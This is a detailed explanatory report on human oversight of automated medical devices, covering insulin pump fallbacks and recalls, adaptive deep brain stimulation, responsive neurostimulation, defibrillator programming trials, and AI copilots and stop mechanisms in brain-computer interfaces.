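Predictive suspension stops insulin delivery when the algorithm predicts that glucose will fall too low, and restarts it when glucose recovers. If the sensor signal disappears for about 20 minutes, a typical system returns to the background rate that the user and clinic set in advance. It keeps delivering insulin because a person with type 1 diabetes cannot go without it for long. Alarms prompt the user to act when these automatic measures may not be enough.

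How well these protections work depends on the direction of the sensor error:

| Protection | Sensor reads too high | Sensor reads too low |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on doses | Reduce the overdose | Do not help, since the dose is too small |
| Predictive suspension | May not start | Withholds insulin the user needs |
| Return to a preset rate | Starts only if the system notices the fault | Starts only if the system notices the fault |
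| Glucose alarms | The low alarm may stay silent | The high alarm may stay silent |

Dose limits are the only protection in the table that works even when the reading is wrong and no fault is detected. A second sensor or a finger-prick blood test could reveal an error that the first sensor misses, but someone must be awake to do the finger-prick test.

### Alarms at night

An alarm helps only if it wakes the user and the user believes it. *Response to Nocturnal Alarms Using a Real-Time Glucose Sensor* (Buckingham et al., 2005) reports that young people with diabetes, filmed as they slept, woke to 29 per cent of individual alarms and 66 per cent of alarm events, in which an alarm could sound repeatedly. The sensors were early and the group was small, but a device that relied on a single beep would have failed to wake them most of the time. Repeating the alarm helped considerably, though each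 repetition left less time to respond.

People also stop responding to alarms that sound too often, a problem clinicians call alarm fatigue. Suppose a user's glucose falls too low on 5 nights in 100, and the alarm sounds every time. It also sounds on 10 other nights because the user is lying on the sensor, which can make it read too low. Two out of three alarms are then false, so a tired user who assumes an alarm is false and goes back to sleep is usually right.

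Designers cannot easily fix this by tuning the alarm. An earlier warning gives the user more time, but it relies on a less certain prediction and so produces more false alarms. Automatic suspension helps because the pump can act on an uncertain prediction without waking anyone. A short, unnecessary pause in insulin normally does little harm, so it makes sense to pause first and wake the user only if glucose keeps falling.

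Hospitals have the same problem, even though their staff are awake and trained. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, said it had received reports of 98 alarm-related events over three and a half years, 80 of which resulted in death. The causes included alarm fatigue and alarms that staff had set wrongly or switched off.

### Recalls of sensors and a phone app

In November 2025, Abbott told users of certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus sensors to check the serial numbers and throw away any affected sensors. Abbott had found in internal tests that some sensors could give falsely low glucose readings. The US Food and Drug Administration warns in *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* that such readings over a long period could lead people to eat too much carbohydrate or to skip or delay insulin.

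Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 14 November, according to the FDA's first alert, which the Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA ALERT* reproduces. By 7 January 2026, the FDA's count of injuries had risen to 860, while deaths remained at seven. The agency placed the recall in its most serious class the next month. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* reports that about 3 million sensors were affected and that about 60 of the injuries and none of the deaths occurred in the United States.

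The reports associate these injuries and deaths with the fault but don't prove that it caused each one. The totals also combine people who decided their own doses with people whose pumps acted on the readings. The difference matters for oversight because a person who feels thirsty and unwell may doubt a low reading and do a blood test, as the FDA advises when readings don't match symptoms. A pump that receives the same reading reduces or suspends insulin at once, and a sleeping user may not notice for hours.

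An earlier fault, like the one in the worked example, went in the opposite direction. Epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled due to risk of incorrect high glucose* (2024) describes a recall of certain lots because a small number of sensors might read too high. Two injuries and no deaths had been reported by then. A system that assumes every doubtful reading is off in the same direction would therefore be wrong in one of these cases.

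A phone app caused a different failure in 2024. Tandem's t:connect app displays data from the company's t:slim X2 pump and gives users limited control over the pump. According to the FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*, version 2.7 could crash repeatedly, with the iPhone automatically restarting it each time. The extra Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery, and if the pump shut down, insulin delivery stopped.

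As of 15 April 2024, the FDA had listed 224 injuries and no deaths. The app could cause harm without sending a wrong dose, because communicating too often drained the battery and stopped the insulin. A safety review that covered only the app's commands could easily have missed this.

Tandem released the faulty version on 12 February 2024 and wrote to customers on 26 March, asking them to install version 2.7.1. In August it told them that batteries might still drain after that update, and on 20 August it released another version to correct the problem. In the meantime, users were supposed to watch the battery closely, have it at or near full charge before going to sleep and carry backup insulin. The advice was sensible, but it relied on users to compensate for a software fault every evening, when they were tired.

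### What automation adds for the user

Manual dosing has its own risks because people forget doses, miscount carbohydrates and cannot adjust insulin in their sleep. Whether hundreds of injuries justify returning control to the user therefore depends partly on how much harm occurs without automation.

In *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*, Kudva and colleagues (2025) assigned 319 adults who already used insulin, in a 2:1 ratio, to Control-IQ+ automated delivery or to their usual way of taking insulin. Everyone had a continuous glucose sensor, so the trial tested the automation and not the benefit of seeing the readings. Over 13 weeks, time in the target range rose from 48 to 64 per cent in the automated group and from 51 to 52 per cent in the other. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day.

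One person in the automated group had a severe low-glucose event, meaning they needed help from someone else. One event is too few to show whether automation changes that risk. Severe lows are generally less common in type 2 diabetes, so the trial provides little evidence about the people most at risk. Tandem funded the trial.

An older trial of Control-IQ, *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown et al., 2019), followed 168 people who used either the automated system or a pump with a sensor that they managed themselves. Time in range rose from 61 to 71 per cent with automation and stayed at 59 per cent without it. People in the automated group also spent slightly less time below 70 mg/dL. Nobody in either group had a severe low, but one person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis. The benefit for everyday control is therefore well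 supported, but detecting a rare dangerous failure would require a far larger study.

Some researchers want to remove the user's remaining task of announcing meals. This is difficult because food can raise glucose faster than insulin delivered under the skin can lower it. A system that waits for glucose to rise responds late, and if it then gives a large dose, the insulin can still be acting after the meal's effect has passed.

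Two small crossover trials in Cambridge tested such systems in 2023, with 26 adults in each and eight weeks on each treatment. In type 1 diabetes, Boughton and colleagues found that participants' glucose was in the target range 50 per cent of the time without meal announcements, against 36 per cent when the same people used a pump and sensor without automation. In type 2 diabetes, Daly and colleagues found 66 per cent, against 32 per cent with the participants' usual insulin treatment. The type 1 participants had begun with poor control, so the results suggest only that people who struggle to announce meals may do better with a system that doesn't require it, even though they have one less way of influencing the dose.

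### What regulators expect of the fallback and the user

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure something in the body and automatically adjust treatment in response. This guidance is not legally binding. If a device's fallback depends on the user, the manufacturer should allow for the user's training, reaction time and access to the controls, and verify that users can perform the task.

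One of the FDA's examples resembles an insulin pump that has lost its sensor. The device alerts the user and continues treatment at a predetermined level. It also shows how much of the drug it has delivered and why it changed mode. Before automatic control resumes, it should prompt the user to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime. Otherwise, someone who injected insulin with a pen during a pump failure could get a second dose for the same high reading.

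The guidance recommends considering delivery limits that count any drug the body has not yet responded to. Like Bainbridge, it warns that a closed loop can hide a growing problem, here a patient's decline. The device should therefore alert the user when it is near its limits, for instance when it has delivered at the maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching the target. With an insulin pump, this alert could reveal that the algorithm has been raising the dose because a tube is blocked.

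Manufacturers should also expect users to trust the device too much, lose track of what it is doing and forget how to manage without it. The FDA suggests letting trainees experience complacency and failed alarms in practice sessions. If the instructions rely on users to recognise a danger and intervene, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that this safeguard is adequate.

In its guidance, the agency makes no specific recommendations on designing with machine learning and advises manufacturers to discuss such designs with it. It does ask them to describe the model, how they trained it, and how well the training data represent the intended patients.

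The FDA refers throughout to IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for this kind of controller. SIST's *Medical electrical equipment* (2008), the Slovenian edition of the standard's original text, covers adaptive controllers and neural networks. According to its introduction, classical software validation may not be enough to keep risks acceptable under all clinical conditions. The IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), the final draft of an amendment, requires the device to show the current target, the measured value and the controller's output, and to provide a way to log them. Manufacturers must also describe how responses vary between patients and within the same patient, whose response to insulin can change after exercise or during an illness.

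The standard is stricter about specifying what the device will do than about establishing what a person can do in time. Johner Institute's *Closed-loop systems*, a consultancy's guide, explains that a device needs alarms if it needs a fallback, and that manufacturers must specify its behaviour in normal and worst-case conditions. One worst case for an insulin pump is a sleeping user whose glucose is already at 50. Tests with alert volunteers at a desk would not show whether that person could wake up, understand the alarm and eat some sugar. A manufacturer who relies on the alarm should therefore test it on sleeping people and have the pump suspend insulin without waiting for a response.

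## Implanted stimulators that respond to brain and heart signals

Some implants measure and act within a fraction of a second, so neither patient nor doctor can follow each decision as it happens. An automated insulin pump, by comparison, takes a new reading every few minutes. The faster implants include brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease and epilepsy, and defibrillators, which have treated dangerous heart rhythms since the 1980s. People oversee these devices mainly by choosing the settings beforehand and checking the recordings afterwards. Brain stimulation complicates this oversight because it can affect the judgement of the patient who reports whether the settings are right.

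### How adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease works

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) sends electrical pulses through thin wires in the brain, usually from a generator under the skin of the chest. In Parkinson's disease it reduces tremor, stiffness and slowness. Continuous DBS stays at the same strength until someone changes it, although symptoms vary during the day as each dose of medication takes effect and wears off. Too much stimulation at the peak of a dose can cause involuntary movements called dyskinesia.

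Adaptive DBS adjusts the strength by using the same wires to record the local field potential, the combined electrical activity of nerve cells near the electrode. Activity at roughly 13 to 30 cycles per second, called the beta band, tends to be strong when symptoms are bad and to weaken with medication or stimulation. Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, describe the loop in Medtronic's Percept generator:

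1. The generator samples the signal 250 times a second and calculates its power in a narrow band around a peak that the clinician has chosen for this patient.
2. It compares that power with one or two thresholds.
3. If the power stays beyond a threshold for long enough, the generator changes the strength of stimulation, within an upper and a lower limit set by the clinician.
4. The change in stimulation alters the brain signal, which the generator measures again.

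With a single threshold, stimulation strength rises towards its upper limit when the signal is above the threshold and falls towards its lower limit when the signal is below it. Each change takes a quarter of a second by default. With two thresholds, the strength rises while the signal is above the upper one, falls while it is below the lower one, and stays constant in between. These changes take minutes, to match the pace at which medication works.

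Suppose a clinician finds that a patient needs at least 2 milliamps (mA) to control her symptoms and tolerates at most 3 mA without side effects. Without medication, her signal averages 1.8 units at 2 mA and 1.2 units at 3 mA, and these averages become the two thresholds. Later, the device is at 2.4 mA when her medication wears off and the signal rises to 1.9. At the default speed, the current takes 2.5 minutes to cross the whole range, so it rises by 0.4 mA a minute and reaches 2.8 mA after one minute. If the signal has fallen to 1.6 by then, the device stays at 2.8 mA.

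The clinician's limits on stimulation strength protect the patient when the signal is wrong. Movement and heartbeats can contaminate the recording, and *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, a study of eight patients, lists wrong adjustments caused by this interference among the difficulties of programming. As long as the limits hold, a false signal can only move the strength to a level that the patient has already tried. Earlier experiments let the stimulation fall to zero, and symptoms sometimes returned. But the tests used to set the limits may miss changes in mood or behaviour, which can take weeks to show, whereas a clinician can see tremor change within minutes.

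### What the ADAPT-PD trial tested

The ADAPT-PD trial, which tested Medtronic's system, enrolled 68 people with Parkinson's disease who were already stable on continuous DBS. Those who tolerated both adaptive modes used each for 30 days in random order, without knowing which was on, and those who tolerated only one used that one. The researchers used diaries to measure the hours in which symptoms were well controlled without troublesome dyskinesia, and compared the results with the same people's earlier period on continuous DBS.

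*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports that 91 per cent of participants met the performance goal with two thresholds and 79 per cent with one. Participants met this modest goal if they lost less than two hours of good time a day compared with continuous DBS, a limit the researchers chose after the fact. Exploratory analyses suggested that good time increased with two thresholds. The single-threshold mode used 15 per cent less electrical energy than continuous DBS.

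All but one of the side effects of stimulation resolved during set-up and adjustment, and no serious adverse event involving the device occurred during the long-term follow-up of about ten months. These results come from people who could use the system. According to *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a review, the analysis excluded about a third of the 68 participants because they did not tolerate adaptive DBS or their signal was inadequate. Of the 45 who remained, 43 chose to continue with adaptive DBS. Participants knew when they had moved from continuous to adaptive stimulation, so their expectations may have contributed to this preference.

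Medtronic (2025) announced EU and UK approval on 13 January 2025 and US approval on 24 February. A medical journal published the trial's main results that September.

In ADAPT-PD, clinicians chose every limit and threshold, tested them over one or two days with each patient on and off medication, and then adjusted them for up to two months. A learning algorithm might shorten this work, and some researchers have begun by tailoring to each patient the signal that triggers a change in stimulation. In a small blinded trial from 2024, which HMP Global Learning Network describes, Oehrn and colleagues identified signals in the brain's motor areas that tracked each patient's symptoms. Patients did better on stimulation guided by these signals than on their usual stimulation. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* reports a system that responds to how long each burst of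 beta activity lasts and that improved walking about as much as continuous DBS.

Letting software choose its own limits is a bigger step than tailoring the signal. If an algorithm could raise the upper limit on stimulation when the signal stayed high, interference could push stimulation to a strength nobody had tested on the patient. A learning system therefore needs outer limits it cannot change.

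### Detecting a seizure before anyone notices it

Responsive neurostimulation treats epilepsy in which seizures start in one or two known places in the brain and have not responded to medication. NeuroPace's RNS System, which the FDA approved in 2013, has a generator set into the skull and leads placed where seizures begin. The system records brain activity continuously and sends a short burst of current when it detects a pattern the doctor has selected.

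*A Review of Microelectronic Systems and Circuit Techniques for Electrical Neural Recording* names three detection methods. The half-wave method picks out waves of a certain size and duration, and the area method measures the area under the signal. The line-length method adds up the differences between successive readings:

line length = |x₂ − x₁| + |x₃ − x₂| + |x₄ − x₃| + …

Line length is the sum of the changes between successive readings, ignoring their direction, so readings of 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 have a line length of 4 and readings of 0, 3, 0, 3, 0 have a line length of 12. It grows when waves get taller or more frequent, as they often do at the start of a seizure. The device compares a recent stretch of signal with a longer-term average, and the doctor sets how large a difference counts as a detection. The doctor can therefore explain each detection by a rule, but could not explain a neural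 network's output that way.

Patients usually have 600 to 2,000 detections a day, according to *Cortical stimulation in pharmacoresistant focal epilepsies*, and a typical burst lasts 100 to 200 milliseconds. At the upper end, that is one detection every 43 seconds. Even at ten seconds each, approving them all would take a person about five and a half hours a day, and every approval would come too late.

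Most of these detections would never have become a noticeable seizure, since patients qualify for the device with as few as three disabling seizures a month. Doctors can accept so many unnecessary bursts because each one is short and patients normally don't feel it. Outside signals can also trigger stimulation. NeuroPace's *RNS® System Physician Manual* (2024) warns that shop security gates and radio-tag scanners can produce signals that the device detects as brain activity.

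The device helps many patients, but the controlled evidence is less impressive than the long-term figures. In a blinded trial of 191 patients, seizures fell by 37.9 per cent in those who received stimulation and by 17.3 per cent in those whose implanted stimulator was inactive. *Epilepsy and Neuromodulation* reports that the share of patients classed as responders did not differ between the groups. After nine years the median reduction was 75 per cent, but by then there was no untreated group for comparison, so changes in medication or in the illness itself may explain part of the improvement.

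Doctors oversee the device through its recordings. *Sleep disruption is not observed with brain‐responsive neurostimulation for epilepsy* describes how they repeatedly adjust detection and stimulation based on these recordings and the seizures that patients report. One patient in *Responsive Neurostimulation of the Anterior Thalamic Nuclei in Refractory Genetic Generalized Epilepsy* also had psychogenic attacks, which resemble epileptic seizures but have a psychological cause. Her doctors could check the recordings remotely and tell her family within minutes which kind of attack she had just had, which spared her several emergency flights to hospital.

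But the device can hold only about 30 minutes of recordings, roughly 2 per cent of a day, so doctors see a small sample. If the detector misses a seizure, the device may not save a recording of it unless someone swipes a magnet over the implant. NeuroPace's *RNS® System Patient Manual* (2025) says that patients may not notice a fault until their seizures become worse or more frequent, and recommends collecting data at least once a day. Epilepsy and its medication often affect memory, and a fault can go unnoticed for longer if a patient forgets to collect the data.

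### What defibrillators gained by waiting

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heart and treats dangerously fast rhythms with rapid pacing or an electric shock. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart quivers and pumps almost no blood. The patient usually loses consciousness within about 15 seconds, and brain damage begins after several minutes. The ICD therefore can't depend on the patient's approval, but it has some time to confirm that the rhythm is dangerous.

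Doctors long believed that an implanted defibrillator (ICD) should act as fast as possible. The MADIT-RIT trial tested this by randomly assigning 1,500 patients to one of three ICD settings. The table shows the share of patients who received each kind of treatment at least once, using figures from the American College of Cardiology's *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality Through ICD Programming* (2012).

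| Setting | Heart rate per minute and wait before treatment | Inappropriate treatment | Appropriate treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 170–199: 2.5 seconds; 200 or more: 1 second | 21% | 27% |
| High-rate | 200 or more: 2.5 seconds | 4% | 13% |
| Delayed | 170–199: 60 seconds; 200–249: 12 seconds; 250 or more: 2.5 seconds | 6% | 8% |

Treatment is inappropriate when the patient has no dangerous rhythm, for instance when the ICD misreads a harmless fast heartbeat. The percentages include pacing as well as shocks, so fewer than 21 per cent of the conventional group may have received a needless shock.

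The risk of death was 55 per cent lower with the high-rate setting than with the conventional one. It was 44 per cent lower with the delayed setting, but that difference could be due to chance. Appropriate treatments also became much rarer without an increase in deaths, probably because many dangerous rhythms stop by themselves if the device waits. It is less clear why fewer patients died, but shocks and pacing can both disturb the heart's rhythm, so avoiding unnecessary ones may have saved some lives.

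The cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff, quoted by Stuart in *AHA*, advised "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy", accepting that ICDs would then miss some important arrhythmias. Boston Scientific, which makes ICDs, funded the trial, but other randomised trials also found fewer inappropriate treatments with slower detection. An epilepsy implant can respond to doubtful signals because an unneeded burst of stimulation does the patient little harm, while an unneeded shock from an ICD is painful and may be dangerous. Settings that suit one device would therefore be wrong for the other.

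A wearable defibrillator, a vest for people at temporary risk, adds a human decision. When it detects a dangerous rhythm, it vibrates, sounds a siren and warns bystanders. The patient can prevent the shock by holding down two buttons. The Heart Rhythm Society calls this a "consciousness test", since a person who can press the buttons is not in cardiac arrest. If nobody responds, the vest gives the shock.

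Kovacs, Burri and colleagues (2021), in *High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators*, counted 10,653 alarms among 456 Swiss patients, who wore a defibrillator vest for two months on average. They examined the 2,996 alarms in which the detected rhythm lasted at least 30 seconds. Interference caused 91 per cent of these, and only 111 were for dangerous rhythms. The vests gave 17 shocks, all appropriate. In another 89 episodes the rhythm was dangerous, but the patients were awake and held off the shock.

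Human oversight worked here despite a very high rate of false alarms. Insulin users can sleep through a false alarm without immediate consequence, but someone who ignores a false alarm from the vest gets a painful shock. The task is also simple, because the patient only has to show that they are conscious, not diagnose the rhythm. A well-meaning bystander who presses the buttons can defeat the test, so the instructions say that only the patient should press them.

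Noordman, Rienstra and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*, propose offering ICD patients a similar choice through a phone or smartwatch. Their hypothetical app would warn the patient before treatment and ask whether to proceed, repeating the question every ten seconds during the first minute. If the phone were missing or the patient did not answer, the ICD would treat the rhythm as it does now. It could also treat the patient despite a refusal above a certain heart rate. The paper lists distraction while driving, anxiety and hacking among the risks.

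### Magnets, programmers and the clinic

Patients can stop some implants themselves, but the controls differ in what they stop and for how long.

| Device | Control within reach | What it stops | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive DBS | Handheld patient programmer | The automatic adjustment, or all stimulation | Pausing the adjustment restores continuous DBS; after a full stop, someone has to switch stimulation on again |
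| Responsive neurostimulator | Magnet held over the implant | Stimulation | Stimulation resumes when the magnet is removed |
| Vagus nerve stimulator | Magnet held or taped over the chest | Stimulation | Normal operation resumes when the magnet is removed |
| ICD | Magnet over the chest, normally used by medical staff | Shocks and rapid pacing | Treatment resumes on removal in most models |
| Wearable defibrillator | Two buttons | The coming shock | Monitoring continues and the alarm may repeat |

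A magnet is the closest thing to a way of interrupting treatment on the spot, because it needs no battery, network or menu. Treatment resumes when the magnet is removed, so it is hard to leave an implant off by accident. However, some ICDs can be programmed to ignore magnets, so staff cannot assume that one will work. The effect also depends on the device and on how the patient moves the magnet. A quick swipe over NeuroPace's implant saves a recording, while a swipe over a vagus nerve stimulator, which treats epilepsy through a nerve in the neck, gives extra stimulation. LivaNova (2022), which makes that stimulator, tells patients to hold or tape the magnet in place to stop side effects.

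A patient in the middle of a seizure may be unable to do any of this. NeuroPace says its device is therefore unsuitable for people who cannot operate the magnet or the home monitor and have nobody to help them. Only a doctor or another authorised person using a programmer can switch it off for longer. A mode for MRI scans also stops detection and stimulation, and NeuroPace advises keeping the device in that mode only briefly.

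When adaptive deep brain stimulation (DBS) needs to be stopped, it is often safest to turn off only the adaptation and continue stimulation at fixed settings. In the ADAPT-PD trial, participants could pause adaptation whenever they felt it wasn't working well, and the device returned to their earlier continuous settings. Some insulin pumps similarly return to a preset rate after losing their sensor signal.

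Stopping all stimulation is riskier. Tremor can return within minutes, stiffness and slowness within about an hour, and problems with posture and walking over several hours. A patient who switches the device off may soon be too slow or shaky to switch it on again. In people who have relied on DBS for years, suddenly losing stimulation, for example when the battery runs out, has occasionally caused extreme immobility and fever that medication did not control, and some have died. Switching off an ICD causes no withdrawal effects, but the patient loses protection immediately and will feel no different until a dangerous rhythm starts.

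### When stimulation affects the patient's judgement

In 1999, Bejjani and colleagues described a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease whose doctors were testing her electrodes. Within seconds of receiving current through a contact just below the intended target, she looked deeply sad, and she soon said she no longer wanted to live. The feeling disappeared within about 90 seconds after the doctors stopped the current. They could identify the cause because they were watching her and her mood changed so soon after the current started and stopped.

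A slower change is harder to recognise, especially if it is pleasant. In 2004, Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old Dutch man who became manic under deep brain stimulation. Reducing the stimulation ended the mania but left him severely disabled. His doctors judged him mentally competent with the stimulator off, and asked him to choose in that state. He chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital rather than be mentally well in a nursing home.

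Stimulation can also affect decisions in patients who are not ill in this way. In an experiment by Frank and colleagues (2007), people with Parkinson's disease chose between options that had been rewarded at different rates. People normally slow down when two options are almost equally good. The patients did so with DBS off, but decided faster with it on. A laboratory choice differs greatly from gambling or overspending, but deciding whether to approve a new setting can also call for slowing down.

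These cases and experiments don't show how often stimulation impairs a patient's oversight, and neither do raw counts of psychiatric symptoms. Such symptoms occurred in 39.8 per cent of participants in the RNS studies, but NeuroPace notes that they may have been unrelated to the treatment. Depression and anxiety are common in people with epilepsy anyway.

The best reply to this concern is that a patient without stimulation is not a neutral judge either, because Parkinson's disease can cause depression and apathy, and its medication can cause compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. Weintraub and colleagues (2010) found impulse control disorders in 17 per cent of patients who took dopamine agonists, a common class of Parkinson's medication, and in 7 per cent of those who did not. DBS often lets patients take less medication. The EARLYSTIM trial randomly assigned 251 patients to DBS with medication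 or to medication alone. After two years, Lhommée and colleagues (2018) found better overall behaviour in the DBS group, including fewer impulse control problems.

On average, then, effective stimulation may improve the patient's ability to oversee it. A few patients may still get worse, and they may be the least likely to complain. Asking the Dutch patient to decide while his stimulator was off was reasonable, although severe disability must also have influenced his choice. A patient's decision is more convincing if it stays the same with stimulation on and off, but testing this takes time, and being off stimulation can be distressing or dangerous.

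A manic patient with a deep brain stimulator may be able to switch it off but see no reason to. Someone else, usually a partner or relative, has to notice the change. Before surgery, patients could agree with the clinic on which changes would worry them, whom it may contact, and when it may reduce the stimulation even if they object at the time. Such an agreement gives other people power over a treatment that the patient may rightly value, so it should be specific.

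Adaptive DBS makes it harder to connect a change in behaviour with its cause because the strength of stimulation varies throughout the day. But the Percept generator can store ten-minute averages of the brain signal for up to 60 days, and clinicians can view these alongside the stimulation strength. To investigate a change, they could compare that record with a relative's notes on when the patient was unusually irritable or elated.

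The patient's own ratings need similar checks, particularly if a learning algorithm will use them to choose settings. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, patients rated their overall well-being at home and gave adaptive DBS higher scores. Such ratings are useful evidence about a treatment meant to make people feel better, but an algorithm that maximised them could drift towards a setting that makes the patient euphoric, because the patient would rate it highly. ADAPT-PD participants also wore a watch that measured their movement for six days in each evaluation period. An algorithm could use such measurements to check whether movement had improved along with mood, but a relative or clinician would still have to report reckless spending.

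## Brain-computer interfaces in which AI completes the user's commands

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands for a cursor, a robotic arm or a synthetic voice. Researchers develop BCIs mainly for people who cannot move or speak because of paralysis. Most BCIs only read from the brain, unlike the stimulators used for Parkinson's disease and epilepsy, which act on it. So the danger comes mainly from what BCIs do on the user's behalf. For example, a robotic arm may tip over a hot drink, or a synthetic voice may say something the user did not mean.

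Brain recordings are noisy, and AI can fill in what they leave unclear. This makes a BCI faster and less tiring to use, but a user who disagrees with the AI may have to correct it using the same noisy signal.

### From brain activity to a movement or a word

Implanted BCIs pick up signals from nerve cells near their electrodes. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) sampled the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second and counted the electrical pulses in each interval of 10 or 20 milliseconds. Electroencephalography (EEG) avoids surgery by recording from the scalp, but the skull weakens and blurs the signal.

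A decoder turns these measurements into a command. A simple one for a cursor multiplies each electrode's pulse rate r by a weight w and adds up the results:

horizontal speed = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

A second weighted sum of the pulse rates gives the vertical speed. During set-up, the user tries to move towards targets on the screen, and the software finds the weights that best reproduce those movements. The pulse rates drift over time, so the weights need regular adjustment. In a speech decoder, a neural network estimates which speech sounds the user is trying to make, and then, in an extra stage, a language model picks the words that best fit those sounds.

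Many BCIs use machine learning to decode brain signals. Newer systems also predict the user's goal, such as the cup someone is reaching for, and correct the movement to match.

### What a copilot added for four people

Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested such a system in a 2025 *Nature Machine Intelligence* study. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), the four participants wore EEG caps. Three had no motor impairment and the fourth was paralysed from the waist down. A decoder turned their brain signals into movements, while an AI "copilot" with a camera inferred what they were trying to do and helped them do it.

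In one task, participants moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other, they used a robotic arm to move four blocks to set positions on a table. All four participants completed both tasks significantly faster with the copilot. The paralysed participant finished the block task in about six and a half minutes with the copilot but could not finish it without the copilot. His cursor performance was 3.9 times as high with the copilot, and the other participants' performance was 2.1 times as high, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*.

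Eduardo Fernández, a neuroengineer, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* that the study had only one patient and that its tasks did not simulate daily life. The study also can't show how a person without the use of their hands would stop the arm, because three participants had no impairment and the patient's paralysis was from the waist down, which normally leaves the hands free to press a button.

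Carle Illinois College of Medicine's *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025) quotes one of the researchers, who hopes that copilots will let people do tasks alone that now require constant help from carers. If they do, there may no longer be a carer in the room who could stop the arm.

### When the AI picks the wrong target

A simple form of shared control takes a weighted average of what the user and the AI command:

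command = (1 − a) × user + a × AI

The number a is the AI's share. At a = 0 the user has full control, and at a = 1 the AI does.

Suppose a robotic arm has a cup of water 30 cm to its left and a bowl of hot soup 30 cm to its right. The user wants the water and commands the arm to move left at 10 cm per second. The AI has guessed that the user wants the soup, so it commands the arm to move right at the same speed.

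| AI's share (a) | What the arm does | Speed the user must command just to hold the arm still |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reaches the water after 3 seconds | None |
| 0.3 | Reaches the water after 7.5 seconds | 4.3 cm/s |
| 0.5 | Stays where it is | 10 cm/s |
| 0.7 | Reaches the soup after 7.5 seconds | 23 cm/s |
| 0.9 | Reaches the soup after 3.75 seconds | 90 cm/s |

If the decoder can't produce a user command above 20 cm per second, the user can't hold the arm back once *a* exceeds two-thirds.

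A high value of a is useful because it reduces the effect of decoding errors, but it is dangerous because it reduces the user's deliberate corrections by the same proportion. At a = 0.7, a decoding error that would have thrown the arm sideways at 10 cm per second moves it at only 3, and a deliberate correction is also cut by 70 per cent. Fernández thinks the UCLA approach helps users without taking control away from them. With a weighted average, that is true while the AI has guessed correctly, but after a wrong guess, whether the user keeps control depends on a.

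A copilot can also revise its guess. Suppose it starts by assigning the soup nine times the probability of the water and checks the user's command every half-second. With a clear brain signal, a command to the left might be three times as likely from someone who wants the water as from someone who wants the soup. Each such command shifts the odds by a factor of three, so the water becomes the more likely target at the third check, after 1.5 seconds. If the signal is so noisy that the factor is only 1.2, this takes 13 checks, or 6.5 seconds. By then, at a = 0.7, the arm has covered 26 of the 30 cm to the soup. People with noisy signals, who most need the copilot's help, may therefore also wait longest for it to correct a mistake.

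The copilot should base these checks on the user's command before the averaging. If it used the arm's actual path, its own push towards the soup would seem to confirm its guess. The designer could also have the copilot lower a whenever the user keeps pushing the other way, as a car does when its driver turns the wheel against the automation.

Some systems skip the averaging and let the user trigger a complete automatic movement with a single brain signal, which amounts to a = 1 until the movement ends. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* notes that such systems can outperform direct control, but that users preferred to have more control. Some may enjoy steering, but continuous steering also lets them change course halfway. Users who trigger a complete movement need a separate way to stop it.

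### A stop signal without a button

A person who is completely paralysed can't use a stop button. They could give a stop command from the brain instead, but a decoder that misreads "left" may also misread "stop".

Suppose a decoder fails once in 1,000 hours and a separate stop switch fails once in 100 times the user needs it. If the two failures are unrelated, they coincide about once in 100,000 hours. If the stop command depends on the decoder, a decoder failure can also disable the stop command, and the user may be unable to stop the device as often as once in 1,000 hours.

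Recent work at Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, shows why designers may still give up a separate switch. CHIP.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that users previously had to press a physical button to start and end speech decoding, but a new prototype detects from brain activity when the user wants to speak. This helps people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, because they may eventually be unable to press the button. It also removes a control that worked even if the system misread the user's brain activity. Neuralink could add the detector and keep the button for as long as the user can press it.

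Other ways of stopping a BCI differ in what they depend on:

| Way of stopping | Does it work if the main decoder fails? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Eye or muscle switch | Yes | A movement the user can still make reliably |
| Dedicated brain signal | Only with separate electrodes and software | A signal the user can produce at will, even when frightened |
| Detecting the brain's response to errors | Only with separate electrodes and software | A user who notices the mistake |
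| Timeout | Yes, if a separate timer controls it | A position in which the device can safely pause |
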